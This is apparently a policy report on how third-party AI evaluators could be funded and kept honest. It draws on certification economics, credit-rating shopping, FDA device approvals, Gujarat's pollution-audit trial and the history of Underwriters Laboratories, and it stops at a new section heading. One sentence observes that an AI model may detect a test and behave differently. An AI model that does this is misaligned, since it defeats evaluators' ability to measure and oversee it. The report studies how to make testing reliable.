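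Strausz points out a drawback of the US law that separated auditing from consulting after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Consulting creates a conflict of interest, but it also provides income that an auditor could lose by being dishonest. Strict independence rules for AI evaluators could likewise leave them with less to lose, particularly small firms with few other customers. This suggests that independent work has to pay well, though it isn't a good argument for letting evaluators advise the companies they test.

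### Shopping for a lenient tester

A developer that can choose its evaluator can pick one who is likely to approve, without bribing anyone. In Lerner and Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), the owner of a product or idea first picks a certifier. The certifier studies the offering and may demand changes before endorsing it, and then users decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users.

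Owners of attractive products choose friendlier certifiers and concede less to users because their users need little persuading, while owners of doubtful products need tough certifiers. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that better technical standards tended to come from organisations friendlier to the companies sponsoring them, which is consistent with this theory. Those organisations write standards and don't test products, so the evidence for AI evaluators is indirect. Still, a popular developer's choice of a friendly evaluator is weak evidence that its model is dangerous, though it is also a reason not to expect much from the evaluation.

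It is also unclear whether regulation would help. Lerner and Tirole find that it can't improve on private choices when the offering is mildly attractive, and that partial regulation makes outcomes worse when the offering is attractive. Their model counts the welfare of the owner and the users, but a dangerous AI system could also harm people who never chose to use it, which strengthens the case for intervening.

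Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, studied a market where shopping did great damage. Credit rating agencies tell investors how likely a bond is to default, and the bond's issuer pays them. In 2007 an analyst at one agency wrote that a product "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

In the model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency gets an imperfect signal of its quality. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand these incentives, while trusting investors take ratings at face value. An agency inflates the rating if its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation. For example, if an evaluator's future profits are worth $5m and a bad system has a 10% chance of failing visibly, the evaluator would pass a bad system for any fee above $500,000. If that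 chance is 1%, the threshold falls to $50,000.

Shopping for a favorable report causes harm even when every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A bad system then has a 10% chance of getting a good report from one agency, a 19% chance of getting at least one from two, and a 41% chance from five. The developer publishes the good report and withholds the others. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that one honest agency serves the market better than two, although two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its results.

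Developers can also look for an evaluator who will accept a narrow assignment. Desai describes an evaluator who agrees to a limited scope and issues a favourable report. Everything in the report could be true, but customers mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system.

### Which results depend on a standard

Most certification theory assumes a settled standard, which AI testing doesn't yet have. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, for instance, Asseyer and Weksler describe certifiers as evaluating goods "against a given standard". Without such a standard, several of the reassuring results above become doubtful.

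- **Full disclosure through competition.** Lizzeri's result probably needs buyers who can compare certifiers' findings. Two evaluators who disclose everything, but measure different things on different scales, may leave buyers little wiser.
- **Honesty through reputation.** Strausz's buyers can tell when a certifier lied. If nobody has agreed what a competent test would have found, an evaluator whose client later causes harm can say that its method was reasonable, and it may be right.
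- **The rewards of toughness.** In Lerner and Tirole's model, users know how sympathetic each certifier is to the owner. If they didn't, a tough evaluator would offer developers a lower chance of approval and no extra persuasion, and would get no customers. Users don't need one common standard for this, but they do need some way to compare evaluators.

The discouraging results still hold without a standard, and most get worse. Bolton and colleagues find that shopping is more likely when tests are less precise. They note that the methods for rating ordinary corporate bonds were more standardised than those for complex mortgage products, whose ratings failed badly. In the example above, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% would cut the chance that at least one of five testers gives a good report from 41% to 5%.

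Even with a written standard, however, someone has to check that evaluators follow it. Bolton and colleagues cite a study of complex debt products from 1997 to 2007 which found that 98.6% of the top-rated portions failed to meet the rating agencies' own stated criteria for that rating.

### Visible quality or interchangeable tests

How a standard affects investment depends on what it lets buyers see. The table shows an evaluator's profit on each of the three kinds of test from the earlier example, assuming evaluators can charge whatever buyers believe a test is worth.

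| What buyers can see | Thorough test | Ordinary test | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Leaves the market | Leaves the market | $5,000 |
| Whether a test is at least ordinary | $5,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| The exact quality of each test | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 |

A minimum standard rescues the market, but it rewards evaluators for doing ordinary tests rather than thorough ones. Buyers pay $105,000 for any test that meets the standard, so a thorough evaluator could save $40,000 by doing an ordinary test instead. If all thorough evaluators do this, only certified ordinary tests remain and thorough testing disappears again. Buyers eventually notice, and the price falls to $80,000.

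Margins can then fall further. If any competent firm can follow the standard, new firms will enter and push the price towards the $60,000 cost of an ordinary test. An evaluator that spent $1m on setting up would recover it after 50 tests at a price of $80,000, after 200 at $65,000, and never at $60,000. An investor who foresees this may stay out because a standard is coming. Buyers would benefit from cheap, adequate tests, but only as long as somebody still found it worthwhile to build the capacity.

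A standard can also protect margins by keeping competitors out. According to *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions*, a minimum standard reduces the number of providers, and the weaker competition raises prices enough to leave consumers worse off. Strict requirements for staff and accreditation would probably have this effect in AI testing. A detailed public test procedure with a single pass mark would do more to make evaluators interchangeable. Investors in unusually good tests should want a standard that requires evaluators to publish graded results and error rates, rather than either of these.

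### Paying evaluators some other way

Many proposals try to stop the tested company from choosing and paying its own tester. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest because the issuers they rate pay them. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, got the three big agencies to accept payment before doing their analysis. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes the reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still bury bad ones, so agencies must also publish every rating automatically.

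An agency paid in advance has little reason to work hard. If accuracy depends on effort on each job, the agency will do the minimum, issuers will expect this, and nobody will hire it. But agencies will still invest in analytical tools that they build beforehand if accuracy depends on those instead. Bolton and colleagues therefore want a regulator to oversee minimum analytical standards. For AI testing, this means that payment reform doesn't really remove the need to agree on standards.

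In Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed that frontier developers pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The top companies would each pay about $10m to $50m, similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none depended on one developer for too long. Their model is the German association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865.

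The main objection is that the money still comes from the industry. No single developer could punish an assessor, but the contributors could together cut their funding if the fund embarrassed them, or leave it altogether. The proposed safeguards are an independent nonprofit to run the fund, a formula for contributions, and sanctions for companies that retaliate against assessors. These protect against pressure from individual companies better than pressure from the industry as a whole. The boiler owners had a good reason to keep paying because the boilers were their own. AI developers bear less of the harm that their systems do to others, which may be why Koivula and Tlaie also want stronger liability laws.

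A fund would buy many tests, so it could learn which assessors do good work and stop hiring the others, an advantage the plan doesn't emphasise. That would restore the threat of lost future income that keeps certifiers honest in Strausz's model. But the fund would have to define who is qualified and which methods it accepts, so it would be writing its own standard.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 that the US government create a federal clearinghouse to accredit AI auditors against minimum benchmarks, fund them through an opt-in industry fee, and assign them to audits. Developers couldn't shop for a lenient auditor because they wouldn't choose their own.

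The obvious danger is political control, since whoever accredits and assigns auditors can exclude unwelcome ones. The proposal warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI safety centre, a nominally independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House. The Federation replies that this weakness is a reason to have private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. That arrangement helps only if the rules for assigning audits leave officials very little discretion.

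Assigning audits by lottery would limit discretion, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat tried something similar. But if every accredited auditor has the same chance of getting work, none gains by doing better than the minimum. The clearinghouse could re-check a sample of audits and give more work to the firms whose findings were confirmed. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because the developers with the most to hide have the most reason to stay out. Stahl and Strausz's argument implies that their absence would be informative, but this would help only if customers or regulators acted on it.

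An evaluator that relies on donations, as METR does, can work without a fee from the company it tests. Donors gain nothing when a model passes, so the evaluator does not have the usual reason to inflate results.

Donors have opinions, though, and critics suspect that evaluators share them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophe. Arguably, a bias in a known direction is easier to allow for than a hidden one. By Lerner and Tirole's reasoning, a clean result from an evaluator that expected to find danger should be more persuasive than one from a friend of the developer. But its warnings should be less persuasive, which is a serious drawback because its donors are mainly paying for warnings. Publishing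 the methods and letting a differently funded evaluator repeat the test would help, provided the developer gave both evaluators access.

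## Statistical studies and a field experiment on rules, uncertainty and auditors

If the theory of waiting is right, companies should invest less when they don't know what the rules will be, and the effect should be largest where the money is hardest to recover. Economists have looked for this pattern among companies in general and among makers of medical devices. Another group ran an experiment on pollution auditors in India. That setting is closer to AI testing because the auditors are third-party testers.

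### Policy uncertainty and company investment

Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty about policy that rises when newspapers cover the subject more often. They checked it against human readings of 12,000 articles. The US index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the two Gulf wars, the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers and the 2011 dispute over the debt ceiling.

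*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compared a news-based index of this kind with the capital spending of individual American companies. Companies invested less when uncertainty about policy and regulation was high, and the relationship was significantly stronger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse.

The difference between companies is better evidence for the theory than the overall decline. A recession can raise uncertainty and cut investment at the same time, even if no company is waiting for the uncertainty to clear. It is less obvious why a recession alone would hit companies with irreversible investments hardest, though it might if those companies are mostly in industries that suffer badly in recessions. Bonaime, Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?*, found the same pattern in acquisitions.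 Companies made fewer of them when policy was uncertain, especially when a deal would be hard to undo, and uncertainty about regulation had some of the strongest effects.

Gulen and Ion also found that investment fell more at companies that depended heavily on government spending. This may be explained at least as well by those companies' worry about losing the government as a customer, whatever the technical rules turned out to be. An evaluator whose clients will appear only if a law passes is in a similar position.

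Szudejko (2016) writes in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)* that uncertainty may lead companies to postpone investments or abandon them. Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017) describes the effect on investment as negative in both the short and the long term. If so, settling a standard late may leave less testing capacity than settling it early would have. Baker and colleagues found lower employment as well as lower investment in sectors sensitive to policy, so uncertainty probably also reduces hiring by AI evaluators, which spend much of their money on staff.

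The index is too broad to show how much unsettled rules matter for AI testing. It follows elections, wars and budget fights, and a standards committee's failure to agree on how to test an AI agent would barely change it. The studies make it more plausible that unsettled rules delay irreversible investment, but they don't show how many more laboratories would exist if one standard were settled.

### The first applicant waits longest

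Medical devices provide a closer parallel because American regulators have often had to judge a product before writing down the criteria. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 high-risk devices in 249 product categories, all submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2007 and later approved. She compared the first device in each category with the first one submitted after that pioneer was approved. The pioneer took 34% longer to win approval, a difference of about 7.2 months. Stern found no significant extra delay for the second or later devices.

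New drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 of them, reviews were about 2% longer for each later place in the order of entry. Drug trials follow a well-established sequence, whereas the evidence the FDA wants for a device can remain unclear until the review is under way. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30m.

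Stern roughly estimates that the delay costs the typical pioneer about 7% of the $94m needed to bring a high-risk device to market, counting only the cost of tying up capital for longer.

Stern checked whether the delay simply reflected unfamiliar technology by looking at heart devices that the FDA had placed in a new category although it already knew the technology. Some later implantable defibrillators, for example, went into new categories because of design changes. The first device in a new category still took five to seven months longer, and being the first of its technological kind made no detectable difference. But the estimate for new technology is very imprecise, with a standard error of more than five months, so new technology could still cause a substantial delay.

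Stern then looked at what happened when the FDA published its evaluation criteria for four groups of heart devices.

| Device | Average approval time before guidance | After guidance | Devices in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Other stents placed in blood vessels | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
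| Catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

Her most cautious estimate, which matches each device with similar ones in categories that never received guidance, is a 6.1-month (41%) reduction in approval time. Other methods give reductions of up to ten months.

These figures rest on only 15 devices whose makers applied after guidance came out. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and it may have chosen categories where reviews were about to speed up anyway. Stern ended her main sample in 2007 because only the fastest approvals from later years would have shown up in the data. The guidance appeared between 2008 and 2010, so some slow reviews of the devices that followed it may be missing. Matching on the year of application should remove part of this bias. The direction of the effect seems believable, but its size is doubtful.

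The FDA wrote its criteria for drug-coated stents after gaining some experience with them. It received the first application in 2002 and published guidance in 2008, by which time it had received five applications and cleared four. If AI testing develops the same way, somebody will have to do the early tests without an agreed method.

Device pioneers at least had the market to themselves for an average of 3.8 years, or 2.8 years for heart devices. An evaluator that publishes a new method has no such protection.

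Stern also asked which companies go first. She classed a heart-device maker as financially constrained if it was privately held, had annual revenue of no more than $500m and didn't belong to a larger or listed company. Depending on how she treated later takeovers, such firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers. This fits the idea that poorer firms lack the money to cover the extra wait, but the evidence is weak, since two of her three comparisons are significant only at the 10% level and the third isn't significant.

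Her data also exclude devices whose makers gave up before approval. If unclear criteria drove some makers away, the delays among approved devices understate the harm.

### Standards, regulation and innovation

Stern's guidance documents clarified an existing legal requirement. A voluntary standard and a new legal requirement may have quite different effects, according to Blind, Petersen and Riillo's *The impact of standards and regulation on innovation in uncertain markets* (2017). They used a survey of innovation among German companies to study innovation efficiency, roughly how much innovation a company gets for its effort.

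| | Low market uncertainty | High market uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standards | Lower efficiency | Higher efficiency |
| Regulation | Higher efficiency | Lower efficiency |

Their argument draws on regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules in their own favour, and information asymmetry, in which one side knows more than the other. Established companies in a settled market can presumably use a standard to burden their competitors. When the market is uncertain, a regulator knows too little to write a good rule, while the companies that draft a standard can pool what they know.

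AI looks like an uncertain market, so the study seems to favour agreeing on standards before passing laws. That may be right, but companies aren't randomly assigned to standards or regulations. Those that innovate efficiently may also be the ones that help write the standards, in which case the study would mistake the companies' own ability for an effect of the standards. AI testing also involves uncertainty about measurement, whereas a German manufacturer may not know whether customers will want its product but still know how to measure it. A standards committee can't resolve uncertainty about measurement by pooling its members' knowledge if none of them knows how to do the measuring.

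*Regulating the Innovators*, a more recent study by Rogers, examined what happened when the FDA moved types of medical device into less strictly regulated classes. Patents filed after a move from the highest class to the middle one drew more citations and had higher market valuations. Moves from the middle class to the lowest brought only a modest improvement. The largest increases in innovation came from smaller firms with less experience of regulation.

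Device makers gained from clearer rules in Stern's study and from lighter rules in Rogers'. A new AI standard could make the rules both clearer and lighter, for instance by replacing an open-ended review with a short list of tests. If investment then rose, it would be hard to tell which change had caused it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons to measure air and water pollution and reports the readings to the plant and the regulator.

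The audit system already had nearly everything that AI evaluators lack. The law set the limit for each pollutant and the format of the report, and auditors had standardised procedures for taking readings. Each four-person team needed degrees in specified subjects and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure, though about 30% submitted none in a given year. The experiment changed none of these rules, so its results show the effect of auditors' incentives under a fixed standard.

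Under the existing system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all the pollutants as within the limit. For fine particles in smoke, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but when engineers from independent colleges took readings at the same places, 59% were over it. Auditors put 73% of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%.

The auditors' prices help explain this. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, and some people said a report could be bought for $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so an honest auditor charging the average price would have lost about $320 on each one. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely looked at them. Industry went to court to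 have the audit requirement thrown out but failed.

The trial covered 473 plants and ran for two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system.

| | Existing system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | From the plant, about $480 on average | From a central pool, $900 |
| Checks on readings | Very little oversight | Engineers re-measure a random 20% |
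| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700 to $1,050 per audit depending on accuracy |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. They already knew how to measure pollution, so better training or stricter certification would probably have achieved little.

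The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. The regulator rarely ordered the harshest penalties for plants slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time for plants at more than ten times the limit, so accurate reports changed behaviour where somebody was likely to act on them. The 0.21 estimate is somewhat fragile, since a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

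The trial's main weakness is that it introduced the reforms as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it separately. The trial therefore does not show whether random assignment would work without the re-checks, or whether paying auditors more would work without either. Duflo and colleagues think that higher pay alone would have done little. They also warn that the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors if the scheme had lasted longer.

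The trial gives a reason not to expect too much from standards and mandates in AI testing. Gujarat had both, and the result was a market for cheap reports with little demand for measurement. An investor who bought good laboratory equipment would have competed with firms that didn't need any. Duflo and colleagues cite separate evidence that more accurate auditors could charge more, so a reputation for honesty had some value, but evidently not enough to keep most reports honest.

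The reform would be harder to copy in AI testing without a standard. The engineers could catch a false reading because they measured the same pollutant, at the same place, by the same method, typically ten days later. If two AI evaluators use different tasks and scoring rules, a gap between their results doesn't show that either was careless or dishonest. The second evaluator would also need the same version of the model and the same access to it. Random variation is less of a problem, because pollution also varies from day to day and the researchers averaged many readings.

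The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the trial is also no evidence that an industry would keep paying into a fund whose audits exposed its problems.

### From manufacturers to testers

None of these studies measures testing firms' investment before and after a standard is settled. The Gujarat trial comes closest, since it followed 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. In both years, auditors offered to do more of the better-paid work than was available. But the researchers assigned plants to firms according to how many certified teams they already had, and the scheme was due to last only two years. So the trial doesn't show whether firms would have trained new teams to get more of the work.

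A rule that requires an outside test costs the manufacturer money but brings the tester income, so it can affect the two in opposite ways. When a regulator relaxes such a rule, device makers may innovate more while the laboratories that served them lose customers. Rogers' results, and those of Blind and colleagues on regulation, therefore can't simply be applied to AI evaluators. A law that slowed AI developers could still greatly increase investment in testing.

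Stern's results apply more directly to the developer that submits to a new kind of evaluation than to the evaluator. The first developer may spend months arguing about what evidence is enough, which gives it a reason to let a competitor go first. Evaluators would then have fewer early clients. Once the criteria are written down, quicker reviews might bring evaluators more clients but less paid work from each.

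The link between uncertainty and irreversible investment is the finding most likely to carry over to AI testing, because it depends on whether an investor can recover the money and hardly at all on what the company makes. The size of the effect could be very different, though. Uncertain rules change a typical manufacturer's costs, but they may determine whether a commercial evaluator has any customers, so an evaluator could react more strongly than the average company.

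To measure the effect on testers directly, a researcher would need to compare the dates when testing firms opened, hired staff and bought equipment with the dates when the standard and the duty to buy tests took effect.

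## Electrical products: laboratories that came before the standards

The dates in American electrical testing fit poorly with the idea that investors wait for a standard. The laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), long the dominant product tester in the United States, opened in 1894. It published its first standard in 1903, and the federal workplace safety agency didn't require approved electrical equipment until the early 1970s.

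### Fires, wiring codes and a fair

When Thomas Edison presented his light bulb in 1879, installers had no rules to follow, so they improvised. By 1881 one insurer had reported 23 fires in 65 New England textile mills. Fire insurers, who paid for the damage, wrote some of the earliest rules. Mike Holt Enterprises, an electrical training company, dates the insurers' national wiring code to 28 March 1893, when the electric light companies still had their own rules. By 1895 the United States had five conflicting codes.

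Engineers, insurers, and telegraph and street railway companies met in New York in March 1896 to agree on a single code. They sent a draft to 1,200 people and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, the minutes of an early meeting include a warning that high standards would "stagnate the whole business".

These codes mainly covered installation, so somebody still had to find out whether a particular switch or socket was fit to install. William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for Boston's fire insurers, had urged his employer to test equipment before it went on sale, but it had refused.

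His chance came with the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, insurers considered refusing to cover the fair because miles of wiring ran close to flammable jute and plaster. Chicago's insurers brought Merrill in to inspect it and wrote the policies at least partly because of his work. Equipment makers he met there asked him how to confirm that their products were safe. With money from fire insurers and some of those makers, he opened a laboratory above a fire station.

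A wiring code came a year before the laboratory, but UL's first product standard came nine years after it. Merrill could work without a product standard because he had the makers' claims to check. His first report, dated 24 March 1894, covered an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and non-absorbent insulation. He found it fireproof but said it did not count as insulation. METR did similar work when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report and assessed whether the company's evidence supported its conclusion. An evaluator can do this kind of work before anybody agrees on a pass mark, provided the developer makes claims specific enough to check.

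UL then developed standards from its tests. It examined similar products repeatedly and worked out the minimum each type should meet. It didn't publish a template for its own reports until 1911.

The asbestos paper also shows how a sound test can miss the larger danger. UL's history acknowledges that the work of UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. The tests correctly found that the material resisted fire, but its fibres later killed people who inhaled them.

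### From insurers' money to makers' fees

Merrill started with equipment worth $350, according to Brady's *129 Years*. In 1895 his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. Bernanke's rule compares the harm from delay with the expected harm from a mistake. By that rule, Merrill's backers had almost no reason to wait. Buildings were burning in the meantime, and the backers would have lost only a few thousand dollars if his methods had proved useless.

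The laboratory received larger sums once it had shown results. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' association, began contributing and later helped pay for a purpose-built fireproof laboratory. Merrill eventually put the insurance business's contribution at a quarter of a million dollars. The insurers didn't need a return from the laboratory itself, because fewer fires meant fewer claims to pay. Paying through an association also meant that no single insurer had to fund tests that its competitors would use for free.

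In 1906 UL began labelling products. A maker that wanted the label had to submit samples for testing and then accept regular inspections of its factory, which gave the laboratory repeat business. UL issued 50 million labels in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923.

UL separated its finances from the insurers' association in 1917 and lived on fees from manufacturers. Liability made the insurers, UL's first backers, nervous and was part of the tension around the split. One official wanted to keep the association out of lawsuits over UL's work, including one about fire hose. Unsettled liability evidently didn't stop UL from growing, although Fathom thinks it keeps firms out of AI testing.

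Clients' testing and service fees then supported the whole organisation, including its work on standards. By the late 1990s, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, UL had annual sales of $351.5m and its staff had written more than 600 safety standards. An investor who waits for a standard before building a laboratory assumes that the standard must exist before testing can earn fees.

### Why buyers trusted the label

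Manufacturers paid for the label because insurers and local officials wanted it. Insurers used it to judge risk. Officials who enforced fire and electrical codes came to insist on outside testing, a practice the government later described as longstanding in the Federal Register (1988). The label also helped sell products, and many American retailers now won't stock electrical goods without a recognised laboratory's mark.

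From 1917, UL had the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's pollution auditors, yet only about half of the products submitted to it passed. Makers owed the fee whether or not their products passed, and UL declined to act as a consultant on products that failed. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, reviewed its findings.

The insurers' role probably mattered most. An insurer that relied on a false UL report could have to pay for a fire, so insurers had a reason to notice bad testing, as well as money and expertise. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, barely looked at the audits it received.

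The evidence is limited because most of it comes from a history that UL commissioned about itself, and because it concerns a laboratory that succeeded. Others may have opened in the 1890s, chosen the wrong methods and closed without anyone publishing their history. UL's case shows that testing can start before standards exist, but not how often such attempts fail.

### Opening the market to rivals

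The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began work in the early 1970s and soon required employers to use approved electrical equipment. Its rules accepted approval by a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and named two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, but gave no procedure for other laboratories to qualify.

*Lenny and Goliath* (Compliance Engineering Magazine, 1995) recounts how MET, a small Baltimore laboratory, sought recognition from OSHA. MET applied in 1974, but OSHA had never put into effect the recognition procedure it published in 1973. The Federal Trade Commission complained twice that this shut out competitors. MET sued in 1982, won a settlement, and sued again in 1987 when OSHA missed its own deadline. A judge then gave the agency 120 days to finish the rule, which it published in April 1988. MET won recognition about 15 years after applying.

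MET's wait shows the effect of lacking official recognition separately from the effect of lacking test standards, two obstacles that usually occur together. Throughout the wait, the law required approved equipment, and detailed test standards existed, most of them written by UL. MET could have used those standards, but it was not officially recognized as a competent tester. After it gained recognition, its product certification staff grew from one employee to 25 by 1992. This is one company's experience, reported by a magazine that plainly sided with it, but it is direct evidence of a tester hiring once the rules on who may test had changed.

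Under the 1988 rule, a laboratory has to meet four requirements:

- it has the equipment, trained staff and written procedures to test each type of product it wants to approve;
- it inspects factories and checks that makers use its mark properly;
- it is independent of the products' makers and sellers, and of the employers who must use approved products;
- it produces credible reports and deals fairly with complaints.

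Recognition lasts five years and covers only named sites and test standards. OSHA's *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)* (2024) counted 21 recognised laboratories in November 2024. The agency expected three new applicants a year and said it usually rejected two of them before assessment. PolicyRisk's *Japan's JET Lab Joins OSHA's Official Safety-Testing Club* (2025) reports that JET, a Japanese laboratory, joined in July 2025, which brings the total to 22 if none has left. OSHA's *Japan Electrical Safety & Environment Technology Laboratories* lists only one standard that JET may test against, UL's own standard for power inverters and related equipment.

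Competition arrived slowly. In 1995 customers could get quotes from several laboratories, and costs and waiting times had fallen, but UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment. MET blamed the special terms that OSHA had given the two incumbents. UL could adopt a new standard immediately, while MET had to apply for permission and wait months or years. When an OSHA auditor concluded that some of UL's programmes appeared to go beyond the rules, the agency reinterpreted the rules to accommodate them. It could hardly shut down a laboratory that most of the industry relied on. A regulator that accredits only two or three AI evaluators could find it just as hard to shut one down.

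OSHA can recognise a laboratory for "experimental" testing of new products that existing standards don't fit. The laboratory proposes a method, perhaps by combining parts of older ones, and OSHA decides whether it gives an adequate level of safety. This part of the scheme looks useful for AI because it lets a regulator approve testers before it has settled every test. But OSHA could compare a proposed method with decades of related standards, while an AI regulator would have much less to compare it with.

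### When makers vouch for themselves

The European Union also has detailed safety standards for electrical goods, but it doesn't make most manufacturers buy an outside test. If a product is rated for 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current or 75 to 1,500 volts of direct current (EC&M, *Fair Trade*, 2009), its maker can declare that it conforms and attach the CE mark, much as American carmakers certify their own cars. The maker must keep a technical file of evidence, and national authorities check products already on sale.

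The European Commission asked OSHA to accept such declarations too. BusinessEurope (2009), an employers' federation, called the American procedures burdensome and restrictive. OSHA refused, saying in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) that nobody had submitted valid statistics on how well self-declaration protects people. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA decides against using EU's electrical safety system*, OSHA also lacked the power to recall or ban products, which self-declaration depends on.

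BMTA's *Consumer Goods in the EU* describes a later European study in which an accredited laboratory examined 120 electrical products bought in seven EU countries and found that 85 of them (71%) failed to meet the relevant standards. Dangerous failures had risen from 17% to 23% in the ten years since a similar study. TIC Council, which Intertek notes represents testing companies, sponsored the study. Those companies would sell more tests if Europe required them. LightingEurope (2025), which represents lighting manufacturers, also found many unsafe or badly labelled products when it bought lights online in 2024. Its members lose sales to cheap rivals that ignore the rules.

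Neither study included a comparable sample of American goods, so they don't show that outside testing would have prevented the failures. LightingEurope blames weak enforcement in online marketplaces, and a seller willing to make a false declaration might also print a false laboratory mark. The figures are better evidence that publishing a standard doesn't ensure that sellers comply with it.

Neither study measured the effect on laboratories, but its direction is fairly clear. European makers can choose to hire an outside laboratory, and many presumably do, but an American maker whose product needs approval has to pay for the first test and then typically for two to four factory inspections a year. BusinessEurope regards this requirement as a burden, but it gives laboratories a steady income they can count on when buying equipment. AI testing could easily follow the European pattern, with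 developers mostly applying agreed methods to their own products.

### Insurers and UL turn to AI

Some insurers are trying to repeat Merrill's success. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind AIUC-1, launched in 2025 with a plan to sell insurance alongside certification, so that it would lose money if its tests missed a fault. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover the same year with underwriters at Lloyd's of London. It assesses an AI system first, and the policy can pay out if the system later performs worse than it did then. This does not require an agreed pass mark, because the insurer only has to measure the same system twice.

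Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An exclusion could still create demand for tests if companies had to pass one to get their cover back, as the Chicago fair in effect did, but not if they simply go without cover.

UL has moved into AI as well. In 2020 it published UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, which calls for a structured argument from the maker, backed by evidence, that the product is safe. Its research arm has supported the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. An insurer can't calculate a premium from the database because it doesn't record how many systems ran without trouble.

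Fire insurers had better information than AI insurers do, because they knew which mills they covered and which had burned. Insurers of customer-service bots could build similar records within a few years, since mistakes are frequent and mostly cause small losses. But insurers of a model that could help somebody make a weapon may see no claims until one too large for any insurer to pay. Insurance is therefore a plausible source of demand for commercial AI testing, but a poor one for frontier testing.

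The insurer's interest in honest tests also depends on who bears the loss. A fire insurer pays when the insured building burns. If an AI system harms strangers and no court holds the developer or its customer liable, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to care how good the test was.

The products UL tested were also easier to test than AI models. UL could set fire to roofing or drop a safe without worrying that the product would detect the test and behave differently, as an AI model may. In 1916 the average test took a month, which was tolerable for an electric iron whose design would stay the same for years. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are about as frequent as a recognised laboratory's factory inspections, but an AI model may change several times between tests.

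Merrill's low-cost start is the part of his example that best applies to AI testing. An evaluator can still begin with a few people, rented computers and a developer's published claims, so its backers' possible loss is small. But a laboratory could buy a lamp to test in a shop, while an evaluator needs the developer's permission to get access to a frontier model's weights or to a model used only internally. No insurer yet has the leverage over frontier developers that Chicago's insurers had over the fair.

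## Cars: detailed standards with and without outside testing

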